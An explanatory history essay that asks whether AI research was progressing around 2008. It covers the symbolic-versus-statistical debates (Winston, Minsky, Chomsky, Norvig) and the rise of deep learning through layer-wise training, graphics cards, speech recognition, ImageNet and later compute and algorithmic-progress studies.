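Expert estimates have remained unstable. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had estimated in 2022. The new date is only three years earlier than the median from the small Oxford poll of 2011.

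## Whether useful applications counted as progress towards intelligence

Everyone in these arguments accepted that AI had become useful by 2008. They disagreed about whether search engines, spam filters and translation programs were steps towards intelligence or a successful diversion from it.

### The complaint from the veterans

Doug Lenat took this view in March 2006, in a talk at Stanford to active and former AI researchers. Two years later, his AI Magazine article *The Voice of the Turtle*, which grew out of the talk, listed ten factors that had delayed "a true strong AI". He saw them as temptations that had drawn researchers away from that goal. His remark that abstracts always report advances fits this complaint, since a field can report advances for fifty years and get no nearer to its original goal if researchers keep choosing problems they expect to solve.

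Lenat had a stake in the argument because he founded Cyc, the hand-written collection of everyday facts. Larry Yaeger of Indiana University told Swaine in 2007 that Cyc began as a plan to enter a whole encyclopedia along with everything its writers took for granted. An encyclopedia gives the date of Napoleon's death, for instance, but doesn't mention that he gave no orders afterwards. Yaeger thought Cyc was the best hope for symbolic AI, if there was any. After more than twenty years on the project, Lenat would naturally regard most other work as a distraction. He could still have been right, but Cyc had not shown that his own approach led to human-level AI either.

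The Mind Machine Project began at MIT in 2009 with an initial $5 million, a five-year timetable and about two dozen members, including Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston, according to MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence*. Neil Gershenfeld, one of its leaders, wanted to "rewind to 30 years ago" and reopen questions he thought researchers had closed too early. He said that AI was stuck on the mind, memory and the body. On the mind, researchers had many methods that each solved a particular problem, but they kept trying to fit everything into one of them, whereas a mind can tackle a problem in many ways. On memory, they had imposed consistent rules, although human memory is full of contradictions. On the body, by which he meant the physical machine, programmers still wrote one instruction after another, although a brain does everything at once.

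The complaint about memory was out of date by 2009. Pearl's networks and the statistical methods that followed were designed to handle uncertain and conflicting evidence, and much of the field had used them for over a decade. The complaint about the mind was fairer. IBM was then building Watson out of more than a hundred separate scorers, but they all served a single task. The project behind these complaints also planned an application, a "brain co-processor" that would detect when someone with Alzheimer's disease needed help and supply, for example, a visitor's name.

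Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, welcomed the project for a different reason. He thought AI's turn to products since the 1980s had left psychologists short of theories, because few other people were trying to work out how a mind might function. By this standard, the field could be in decline even if it produced a lot of working software.

### The MIT panel of 2011

On 3 May 2011, MIT opened a symposium for its 150th anniversary with a panel of pioneers in the study of the mind. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio introduced it with a list of recent successes, including web search, Watson and the vision systems in cars. He said that each performed at a human level in a narrow domain, but that none was intelligent. He wanted a new basic research effort combining computer science with neuroscience and cognitive science.

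Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for most of its existence, offered to simulate Minsky's account of the previous twenty years of progress. In the panel transcript, InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, he apparently says nothing before announcing that the simulation is over. He admitted that many people would dispute the suggestion that there had been no progress, but he thought nobody would deny that there could have been more.

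Winston traced the trouble to the 1980s, when AI turned out to be useful. He said the field never recovered from the "commercial distraction". When the Cold War ended, sponsors became more interested in short-term goals and demonstrations. He thought the worst problem was that researchers had split into communities around mechanisms, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and probabilistic inference, each with its own conferences and job advertisements. Members tend to work on problems their mechanism can handle, which may not be the fundamental ones.

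The split was real, but it had a benefit that Winston left out. One of the communities he was complaining about kept working on neural networks when they were unfashionable, and these networks later turned out to handle vision, speech, translation and much else. If those researchers had always picked the most fundamental problem and the method that suited it best at the time, they might well have abandoned neural networks.

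Less than two months after the Fukushima nuclear plant melted down, Minsky asked why there were no robots to send in and fix it. He said robotics had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s, "then something went wrong", and that students now built robots that danced or played football without making them any smarter. The next day, according to MIT News' *Of minds and machines*, Rodney Brooks told the symposium that machines from his company iRobot were measuring radiation at the plant. This only partly answered Minsky's complaint, because measuring radiation is much easier than repairing a reactor.

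His account of the history was more doubtful. The phonetician Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (2011), wrote that most people in related fields believed the exact opposite. They thought the AI of the 1960s and 1970s got stuck because it treated intelligence as applied logic, and that practical progress resumed in the 1980s when researchers began to treat it as applied statistics. A former student of Minsky's wrote in to say that Minsky disliked formal logic too, and wanted research on the structures of the mind, which he didn't expect to be logically consistent.

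Some younger researchers were also dissatisfied. Braun (2011), in *Machine Learning*, complained that even the most successful methods in his field showed no sign of real understanding of the data, and that his colleagues seemed content to carry on as they were.

### Winston's other verdict

In 2007, four years before the panel, Winston had sounded much more cheerful. He told Swaine that AI had "become more important as it has become less conspicuous", and that it was hard to find a big system that didn't depend partly on ideas from AI. This is compatible with what he said in 2011, when he was asking what anybody had learned about intelligence rather than how useful AI had become.

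Other defenders of the applications also made careful claims about them. Brooks thought web data and cheap computing had taken AI across a threshold, but he told the 2011 symposium that perception was "still largely unsolved" for robots. He pulled keys from his pocket and said he wasn't at all confident that he could design a robot to do the same. He thought this would be far harder than designing a plane to fly itself from Boston to Los Angeles, because conditions in a pocket change every few milliseconds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the record "not dazzling, but still impressive", because many applications that seemed nearly impossible in the 1980s had become routine.

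Nello Cristianini of the University of Bristol gave lectures on the same question to a neural-network conference in 2008 and a machine-learning conference in 2009. Cristianini (2010), in *Are we there yet?*, credited statistical methods with most of AI's success stories of the previous decade, from recommendation systems to machine translation, and called the achievements spectacular. But he wanted the field to assess the limits of these methods and consider the next steps towards machine intelligence. He compared the field with a conference near London in 1958, where about 200 people spent four days discussing whether machines can think. Its sessions covered translation, speech recognition and learning, much as a modern programme would. Cristianini wrote that the participants wanted both to understand intelligent behaviour in nature and to create it in machines. The applications of the 2000s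 were obviously relevant to the second goal, but it was much less clear what they contributed to the first.

Terry Winograd praised machine learning but denied that its products would converge on human-like intelligence. He also called the older approach to AI "a dead end". He thought that anyone who wanted human-like intelligence would need a deep understanding of how real nervous systems are built and how they operate.

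### What a trillion words could do

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, wrote the best-known defence of learning from data, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that language researchers should stop acting as if their goal were elegant theories. They suspected that language has no short theory like the formulas of physics, since even an incomplete grammar of English fills more than 1,700 pages.

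Their main evidence was a collection Google had released in 2006, which gave the frequency of every sequence of up to five words in a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and nobody had marked the nouns and verbs. But it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, a carefully corrected collection one of them had used as an undergraduate, and they thought its size outweighed its faults. In their experience, simple models with a lot of data always beat elaborate models with less. Translation programs, for example, had once relied on elaborate grammatical rules but now relied mostly on huge tables of memorised phrases. Programmers added general rules only where they worked better than memorising, as with dates and numbers.

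More data could also change what a method could do. James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that removes an unwanted object or person from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions. Halevy and colleagues concluded that many tasks have a threshold number of examples, beyond which the examples cover nearly everything people care about.

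This explains why speech recognition and translation had gone so well even though they are harder than many other language tasks. People transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons, leaving behind enormous numbers of worked examples. By contrast, the only people who diagram sentence structure for a living are specialists whom researchers pay to do it.

The argument also counted against projects such as Cyc. Project Halo, another attempt to write knowledge down formally, had encoded a chemistry textbook well, but for $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding the web's trillion pages would cost $10 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's yearly economic output.

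Halevy and colleagues wrote that the trillion words could supply a complete model for some tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". They rejected the idea that researchers had to choose between hand-written grammars and counts of word sequences, and described work that combined logic with statistics. One program identified kale as a vegetable that helps prevent osteoporosis by finding one statement that kale is high in calcium and another that calcium helps prevent the disease. Some readers still took the article as an attack on structured knowledge. The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009) remarked on the vitriol in one response.

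### Chomsky's bees

At the MIT panel, Pinker asked about this turn to statistics. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that statistical work on language had had some successes and a lot of failures, and that the successes he knew of all combined statistics with some fundamental property of language.

Chomsky's example was how a child might find the words in continuous speech. In 1955 he had assumed that probabilities were enough. Someone who has heard the start of "elephant" can predict the next sound, but almost any sound can follow the end of the word, so a sudden drop in predictability should mark where a word ends. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better with the added rule that each word has one main stress, and better still if it also uses the rhythm of whole phrases.

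Chomsky thought that work that ignored the structure of language succeeded only in an odd sense, because it counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. He said that someone who statistically analysed enough film of swarming bees could predict the next swarm better than any bee scientist. Bee scientists wouldn't care, because they want to know how bees communicate, which they study with experiments such as making bees fly to an island to see whether they leave a trail of scent. Similarly, someone with enough film of the view from Chomsky's window could predict how the leaves would blow about better than anybody in the physics department, without learning any physics.

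### Norvig's reply

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), Peter Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the measure of science. But he argued that science and engineering develop together, and that a working program is "evidence (but not proof)" that the model behind it is at least partly right.

Norvig also disputed Chomsky's claim that there had been "a lot of failures". He reported that every major search engine and speech recogniser used probabilities learned from data. Translation programs covered about 4,000 pairs of languages, and a statistical program was the best for every pair except Japanese and English, where it tied with one that also used rules. This is good evidence against the claim of failures, but not against Chomsky's bee example, since Chomsky had already granted that such methods can predict well. Norvig also remarked that statistical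 theories of communication earned trillions of dollars a year, and Chomsky's well under a billion. This is weaker evidence, because revenue measures what people will pay for. Norvig himself admitted that the comparison might seem crass.

Norvig's better arguments were about language. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that English speakers had never encountered "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse, yet only the first is grammatical. He took this as an objection to simple probabilistic models. Fernando Pereira later trained a fairly simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it rated the grammatical version 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books from 1800 to 1954, which could not include Chomsky's sentence, and still got a ratio of about 10,000.

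A program can do this because it gives new sequences a probability above zero. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10¹⁵ possible three-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most a thousandth of them. The program therefore has to reserve some probability for sequences that aren't in the text, and it can estimate each one's probability from its parts.

Norvig conceded another of Chomsky's old objections. English speakers say "I never, ever, ever fiddle around" but "She never, ever, ever fiddles around", however many times they repeat "ever". If four or more words separate the subject from the verb, a program that predicts each word from the previous four can't use the subject to choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles". Google's five-word sequences had this limit, so counting them could never have captured all of English. But the objection applies only to models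 that use a small, fixed number of preceding words. By 2011 researchers also had probabilistic models that worked with the tree structure of a sentence.

The essay also shows that counting can correct a theory. English schoolchildren learn "I before E, except after C". In a trillion words of text, "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. Adding the exception lowers that to 75%, because words that break it, such as "science" and "ancient", are more common than words that follow it. Norvig admitted that a table of all four-letter sequences might be ten times more accurate and still give no concise insight into how spelling works. Such insight would require a model that accounts for sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from.

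Norvig traced the disagreement to a division the statistician Leo Breiman had described in 2001. Most statisticians assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and try to estimate its details. A minority, which included many AI researchers, looks for any function that predicts new data well and doesn't expect its form to match the process in nature. Breiman objected that the majority draws conclusions about its model, which may be wrong if the model represents nature poorly. Chomsky criticized the minority for never finding out why anything happens.

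### Whether imitation teaches anything

The critics' argument depends on the premise that a program can imitate intelligent behaviour from data without anyone learning about intelligence from it. A program can certainly produce the right behaviour in the wrong way, and Norvig agreed that nobody chooses the third word of a sentence by looking up the previous two in a table. But people can still learn what the task requires by studying where the program fails, or how its accuracy changes with more data. Liberman went further and compared the new statistical tools with the microscope and the telescope, because they reveal patterns in language that nobody had been able to see.

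The computational linguist Martin Kay gave a more careful version of the critics' case in a 2005 speech that Liberman quotes. Kay argued that much of the ambiguity in language is a matter of what the world is like and what it would be reasonable to say about it. Programs had no model of the world, so they used statistics about neighbouring words. For example, a program might use the fact that "bank" next to "river" usually means the edge of the water, without having any model of what a river is. Kay called such statistics an "ignorance model". He thought they were a reasonable stopgap, but that people should expect very little from them.

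One of Norvig's examples helps to show when the difference between predicting and explaining matters. Before the US Supreme Court sits, every justice shakes hands with every other. For n justices the number of handshakes is

h = n × (n − 1) / 2

because each of the n justices shakes n − 1 hands and this counts every handshake twice. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices gives exactly the same predictions, as long as the court has no more than nine members. If Congress added a tenth, the formula would give 45 and the table would give nothing. An explanation is more useful than a list of past cases when something new comes up, so the behaviour of a program on unfamiliar cases is some evidence of whether it has learned more than a list.

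### What each side wanted to see

Minsky proposed a test in 2009 that both sides could have used. A machine would have to follow a simple children's book well enough to retell the story without copying it, or to ask sensible questions. Winston's interest in stories led him to a related example. A man lifting a glass is drinking, and so is a cat with its mouth open under a dripping tap. The two scenes look nothing alike, but Winston thought people recognise both as drinking because they see the same story in each, about thirst and liquid moving into a mouth.

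But Winston also wanted researchers to understand why a program passed. His method had five steps: describe the behaviour, state the computational problem, propose a solution, build it, and then extract the principles that made it work. Without the last step, he said, researchers would be like the Romans, who could improve their catapults but could not understand them without Newton's mechanics.

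Chomsky looked for evidence in experiments that separate possible causes. He described one by a group in Milan, who gave people sentences from languages that were new to them. Some sentences followed the principles that Chomsky believes all human languages share. Others followed invented rules, such as always putting the negative word third. The brain's language areas responded normally to the first kind but not to the second. A statistical program that learned both kinds would not have impressed Chomsky, because he wanted to know why people treat them differently.

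Norvig would have expected a rival theory to account for what people actually say, including irregular uses. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet someone once wrote "it quaked her bowels". A theory that only sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical must either classify this one as ungrammatical or accept many worse ones, whereas a probabilistic model can assign it a low probability.

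### Prediction and explanation since then

The data side's predictions have held up much better. Language models that learned mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text can summarise a children's story they have never seen and answer sensible questions about it, which is roughly what Minsky asked for. They also learned much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat's staff had been entering by hand. Kay's stopgap went much further than he expected because a program that predicts text well enough has to represent much about the world the text describes.

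The winning systems departed from some of the advice from 2009, however. Halevy and colleagues were right to recommend learning from unlabelled text, but they also advised researchers to rely on the words people already use, because abstract representations with no counterpart in language "are hard to learn or validate". Neural networks learn and depend on such representations. In *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Gupta (2017) credited progress in vision since 2012 to deeper models, more computing power and large sets of labelled pictures, and noted that the models had kept growing while the data sets had not. The simple methods of 2009 would probably not have achieved the same progress with more data alone.

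Winograd's forecast has also held up poorly. Machine learning produced general-purpose systems without their designers first having to work out how nervous systems operate. He could still reply that these systems are not very human-like, since they learn differently from people and make mistakes that no person would make.

The result is more mixed on explanation. Chomsky said at the panel that it was impossible to learn certain features of grammar by association, induction or any other simple mechanism. One of his examples was the question "Can eagles that fly swim?", in which "can" belongs with "swim" although "fly" is nearer. Language models handle such questions without any built-in grammar, which is strong evidence against the general claim that nothing can learn these patterns from examples. It is much weaker evidence about children, who learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words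 a large model needs and may well start with something the models lack.

A model's success also doesn't explain how it works. Norvig conceded in 2011 that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one by one, and today's models are far larger. Researchers can alter a model's internal connections and watch what changes, which is closer to the bee scientists' experiments than to filming the swarm. They have learned something about how particular models handle particular tasks this way, but they are still far from Winston's fifth step.

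## Progress that was hard to see in 2008 and how it looks in hindsight

The research that mattered most later played almost no part in the 2008 dispute. Between 2006 and 2011 a few groups learned to train neural networks with many layers, moved the training onto graphics cards and got good results in speech recognition. Another group collected millions of labelled photographs. This work came together in an image recognition contest in 2012, and deep learning then took over one area of AI after another. Whether this shows that the optimists of 2008 were right about the state of the field depends on how the work looked at the time and how much of the later success it explains.

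### Training a network one layer at a time

Each unit in a neural network multiplies the signals it receives by the strengths of its connections (the weights), adds up the results and passes on a signal based on the sum. The standard training method, backpropagation, became well known in 1986. It compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards from the last layer to the first to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. With many layers, the correction tends to shrink on the way back, so the weights in the early layers barely change. Most researchers therefore used only one or two hidden layers, the layers between input and output.

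Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, got round this by training each layer separately before training them all together. They used the MNIST handwritten digits, and the procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The program shows the first layer a picture. Each unit turns on or stays off at random, with a probability that depends on the pixels and the weights.
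2. Working backwards from the units that turned on, the program reconstructs the picture, then checks which units the reconstruction would turn on.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the reconstructions become more like the real pictures.
4. After many pictures it freezes this layer and uses the layer's activity as the data for training the next one.
5. The top layer also receives the correct labels.
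6. A slower procedure then adjusts all the layers together.

The rule for adjusting a weight in the third step is

change in weight = ε × (share of real pictures − share of reconstructions)

where each share is how often the pixel and the unit are on together, and ε is a small constant. If they are on together in 30% of real pictures but 20% of reconstructions, and ε is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.01. The rule needs no labels, so the lower layers can learn from any pictures at all.

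The network had three hidden layers and 1.7 million weights. It misclassified 2.49% of the test digits after the layer-by-layer stage, and 1.25% after about a week of training in total. A support vector machine had misclassified 1.4%, and the best ordinary neural networks about 1.5%.

This was a small win of 125 mistakes instead of 140 on 10,000 test digits, and luck alone could easily change either number by about 11. The comparison also covered only methods that had no information about which pixels were next to each other. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, had reached 0.4% error in 2003 with the help of distorted copies of the training digits. Hinton and his co-authors listed that result in their table and acknowledged that their network was not designed for natural photographs, had no systematic way of handling changes such as a shift in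 an object's position, and needed someone to separate each digit from its surroundings first.

A sceptic in 2006 could fairly have said that the paper only slightly improved results on a nearly solved test. It mattered because a network with several layers had learned well at all, but readers had to know about earlier failed attempts to appreciate that.

### Graphics cards

Networks of this kind stayed small because training was slow. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, listed four recent networks with 1.6 million to 3.8 million weights. They wanted to train one with 100 million, which would have taken several weeks on an ordinary processor.

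Raina and his co-authors used a graphics card, the Nvidia GTX 280. It had 240 simple processing cores, because drawing a scene in a video game means doing the same arithmetic for a huge number of points at once. Training a neural network is similar, since most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. The main difficulty was moving data to and from the card. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic. They therefore kept the weights on the card throughout and sent the training examples in large batches.

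The graphics card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core processor, with the biggest advantage on the largest networks. For a network with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the processor took more than a day. The advantage was only about tenfold for another design, in which each unit took input from only one patch of the picture. These experiments measured speed, so they did not show that bigger networks would be more accurate.

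AI researchers had little to do with creating the hardware. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that neural networks won a "hardware lottery". Companies spent billions of dollars on chips for computer games, and the chips happened to suit this one approach to AI. Anyone who judged the field by its ideas in 2008 would have had no reason to look at the games market.

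### Speech recognition from 2009 to 2011

Speech recognisers of the 2000s cut a recording into very short slices and used a mixture of bell curves to judge how well each slice matched each possible speech sound. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton replaced the bell curves with a deep network, trained on a graphics card, that took 11 slices at a time as input. Its error rate for speech sounds in the TIMIT recordings was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method in their table.

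*New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the early neural network results in speech recognition as "only slightly superior" to those of the best existing system. Researchers at Microsoft became interested because the two systems made very different mistakes, which suggested that the network was picking up something the older system missed.

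The large gains came when companies tried deep networks on harder tasks. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) collected results from Microsoft, Google and IBM. The table gives word error rates, except for Bing, where it gives the sentence error rate.

| Task | Older method | Deep network | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
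| Telephone conversation (Switchboard) | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
| Google voice input | about 16 | 12.3 | 23% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |

The companies had tuned their older systems for years, so weak baselines can't explain much of the gains. The largest gain, which Microsoft published in 2011, was on telephone conversation, where scores had levelled off. Microsoft's network learned from 309 hours of speech and matched an older type of system that had used about 2,000 hours and several passes over each recording.

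More than half of the improvement in the Switchboard experiments came from depth. A network with a single hidden layer got 29.4% of the words wrong, which was worse than the older method. Adding neighbouring slices of sound to its input reduced this to 25.7%. Spreading the same 45 million weights over seven layers instead of one reduced it to 19.6%, and smaller refinements brought it down to 18.5%. Training the layers one at a time beforehand, the idea from 2006, reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point.

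An optimist in 2011 could have used these results as strong evidence of progress, but they came too late for anyone arguing in 2008.

### ImageNet and the contest of 2012

Vision researchers usually worked with small collections of pictures. Even in 2011, the PASCAL contest's training set was not much bigger than the 9,298 handwritten digits Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, had used in the late 1980s. Fei-Fei Li's group published a much larger collection, ImageNet, in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and paid thousands of people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the pictures. ImageNet eventually contained 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

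The yearly ImageNet contest began in 2010, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test picture, and it counted as an error if none was right. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won with 15.3%, or 16.4% without the extra ImageNet pictures they had used. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%, so without the Toronto team the contest would have shown no progress between 2011 and 2012.

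The winning program was a convolutional network with eight layers and 60 million weights, which took just under a week to train on two graphics cards. Its designers didn't first train the layers one at a time. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when the result was announced, Li asked LeCun whether these models differed much from those he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were "exactly the same".

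He was exaggerating, because the network also used a simpler type of unit that learned faster and a new technique, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't rely on particular combinations of them. But the basic design was more than twenty years old. AI research in the late 2000s therefore shares any credit for the 2012 result with research from the 1980s and with the games industry.

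### How other researchers received the work

According to Cardon and colleagues, conferences rejected papers on neural networks from 1995 to 2007, and only about five laboratories knew how to make the networks work. A vision researcher called neural networks "a has-been field" until 2010. When LeCun was a guest professor at that researcher's laboratory, nobody wanted to eat with him. After NIPS turned down the neural network group in 2007, its members organised their own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver and drove participants there.

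The usual objection to neural networks was that their training had no mathematical guarantee of finding the best solution. Training a program is like looking for the lowest point in a landscape where height represents error. A support vector machine's landscape is convex, shaped like a single bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill is certain to reach the bottom. A neural network's landscape can have many hollows, and the program may get stuck in one where the error is still high. LeCun called his talk in Vancouver "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" and showed results in which neural networks did better than support vector machines. He later argued that if a method works in experiments without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is unsuited to the problem.

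The researcher also remembered a practical objection. When LeCun said that his ten-layer network matched the fashionable methods, colleagues asked what was new about that. LeCun answered that there wasn't enough data. He turned out to be right, but their objection was fair given the evidence, because a complicated method that only matches a simpler one is normally not worth adopting.

The story of rejection is somewhat exaggerated. In 2007, the year of the breakaway meeting, NIPS also had Hinton teach a tutorial on the new method, *Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton 2007). The work on graphics cards appeared at ICML in 2009. That same year, NIPS held a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition and accepted a paper on audio classification by Lee, Pham and colleagues. *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks* (2009) stated that deep learning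 had "gained significant interest". The harshest memories come from anonymous interviews in 2018, after neural networks had succeeded. The vision researcher also remembered the 2012 scores only approximately, as 17% and 27%.

In 2008, deep learning was an unfashionable field with few researchers and a small presence at the main conferences. A well-informed observer could have known about it, but had little reason to think it more promising than a dozen other niche fields.

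### More computation after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train 123 milestone systems since 1952. Before 2010, the number doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with the improvement in computer chips. Afterwards it doubled about every six months. Over five years, the earlier rate multiplies training computation about sevenfold and the later rate about a thousandfold.

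By this measure, most of the late 2000s belong to the slow era. The data has no sharp break, and the results barely change if the deep learning era starts in 2012 instead of 2010. The earlier trend is less certain because it rests on only 19 systems over 58 years. Someone also had to decide which systems were milestones, and a system from 2007 is more likely to be on the list if it led to later work.

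At the old rate of growth, the 70-fold speed-up from graphics cards would have taken about eleven years, so researchers who switched to them in 2009 could run experiments that would otherwise have had to wait until about 2020. This helps explain why progress could suddenly accelerate, and why people who extrapolated from the previous twenty years didn't expect it.

The computation used to train the most demanding models has kept growing rapidly, by about fivefold a year according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The models have also become far more capable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports lengths of up to 27 hours for public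 models, mostly on software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

### How much the later gains owe to the late 2000s

If these gains came mainly from ideas that researchers already had in 2008, the field was in better shape than the sceptics thought. The case for that is weaker if the gains came from later ideas or bigger computers. Several recent studies try to separate these causes, but none goes back further than 2012.

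The effects of data, computation and algorithms are difficult to separate because all three grew at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training data grows 2.5-fold a year and that algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year. More data also takes more computation to process, so the effects of those two overlap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that computation and algorithms have advanced so closely together that it is hard to tell which one improved the models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that changing some assumptions could alter some estimates nearly tenfold.

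Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training old and new designs side by side. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They measured how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one, so a method that needs a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10. Their old method was the LSTM, a 1997 neural network design with a form of memory.

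In small experiments, all the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9. But the advantage of one of them, the Transformer, grew with the amount of computation. The Transformer is a network design from 2017 that nearly all large language models use. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they estimated

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 352 is the gain from the Transformer, 3.7 is the gain from a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of training data, and 2.6 covers everything else. Because gains multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms, and on that scale the Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total. Both came well after the late 2000s.

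The estimate is uncertain because it extends results from small models to ones that used up to a million times as much computation. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, leaving a factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues can't account for.

If they are broadly right, though, a good idea could easily have gone unnoticed in 2008. A milestone system of that time used at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than the smallest models in this comparison. Someone who invented the Transformer in 2008 would probably have seen at most an eightfold gain, and might have seen none with ordinary processors and small data sets. Gundlach and colleagues draw a similar lesson for the present, and add that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones until they run at a large enough scale.

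In another experiment, better data accounted for more of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with every combination of seven model designs and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better designs. They caution that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of the newer designs may have been to make very large models possible. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that began collecting pages in 2008, so these gains depended partly on work from the late 2000s that people then would not have counted as progress in AI.

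Image recognition drew more on work from the period. In a calculation cited by Leech and colleagues, Arora and Zhang found that someone who knew the best practices of 2011 would have to be told 1,032 bits of information, about as much as 129 characters of plain text, to build a network that is 95% accurate on ImageNet. Such a short message could still have been extremely hard to find, because there are 2¹⁰³² possible messages of that length, so the field was not necessarily close to success. The network would also have needed far more computation than most researchers had in 2011.

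The late 2000s seem to have contributed mostly groundwork: large datasets, software for graphics cards, and evidence that deeper neural networks perform better. Researchers already had the basic training method, and they made the most valuable changes to language model design later.

### What later success can show

The success of deep learning proves that some useful ideas existed in 2008, but it is much weaker evidence that AI research in general was progressing. Suppose a field has 100 research groups. All of them might make steady progress, or 95 might refine methods that lead nowhere while five develop the method that later takes over. An observer twenty years later would see the same success in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the other 95 groups, such as test scores from the time.

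For vision, this evidence is mixed. Scores on the PASCAL contest were rising before 2012, so the average project was probably achieving something. But most of those gains came from methods that researchers soon abandoned. The vision researcher described the 2012 result as more or less discarding "ten years of intelligence, fine-tuning, and sophistication". Work can be progress by the standards of its time and still contribute little to later research. It can also have a large influence without improving results much at first, as Hinton's 2006 network did when it barely beat the best score.

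Observers in 2008 also had no reliable way to pick the winner. Suppose there were 20 unfashionable methods whose supporters all said that they only needed more data and faster computers, and that one of them was right. Suppose also that the right method had a 60% chance of a small early win, like the one on handwritten digits, and each of the others had a 30% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a method with such a win is the right one is

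(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.095

The early success raises the probability from 5% to 9.5%, but a sensible observer would still expect the method to fail. The numbers are invented, and someone who knew the research well might have put the chances higher. The calculation shows only that a sceptic could have reasoned correctly in 2008 and still been wrong about neural networks.

Hinton, LeCun and their colleagues kept working on neural networks while the approach was out of favor, with some funding from a Canadian institute. They had reasons as well as luck, and LeCun's claim that the networks needed more data proved correct. A field is arguably healthy if a few groups pursue unpopular ideas, even when most researchers choose wrongly, but depending on about five laboratories for its most important idea is precarious. Other people might also have revived neural networks once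 graphics cards and large data sets were available, in which case the persistence of those laboratories mattered less.

Even the researchers whose method succeeded were partly wrong about why it would work. In 2006 their main idea was that a network should first learn from unlabelled data, one layer at a time. By 2013 Deng and colleagues reported that this was unnecessary when there was plenty of labelled data, because its main effect was to start the weights at about the right scale, which could be done more simply. A few years later, language models began to learn first from huge amounts of unlabelled text and only then from examples chosen by people. They train all their layers together and use a different learning rule, but the two stages come in the same order that Hinton and his co-authors used in 2006. The idea would have looked like a useful accident in 2013, but in 2026 it looks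 like an early version of the standard method.
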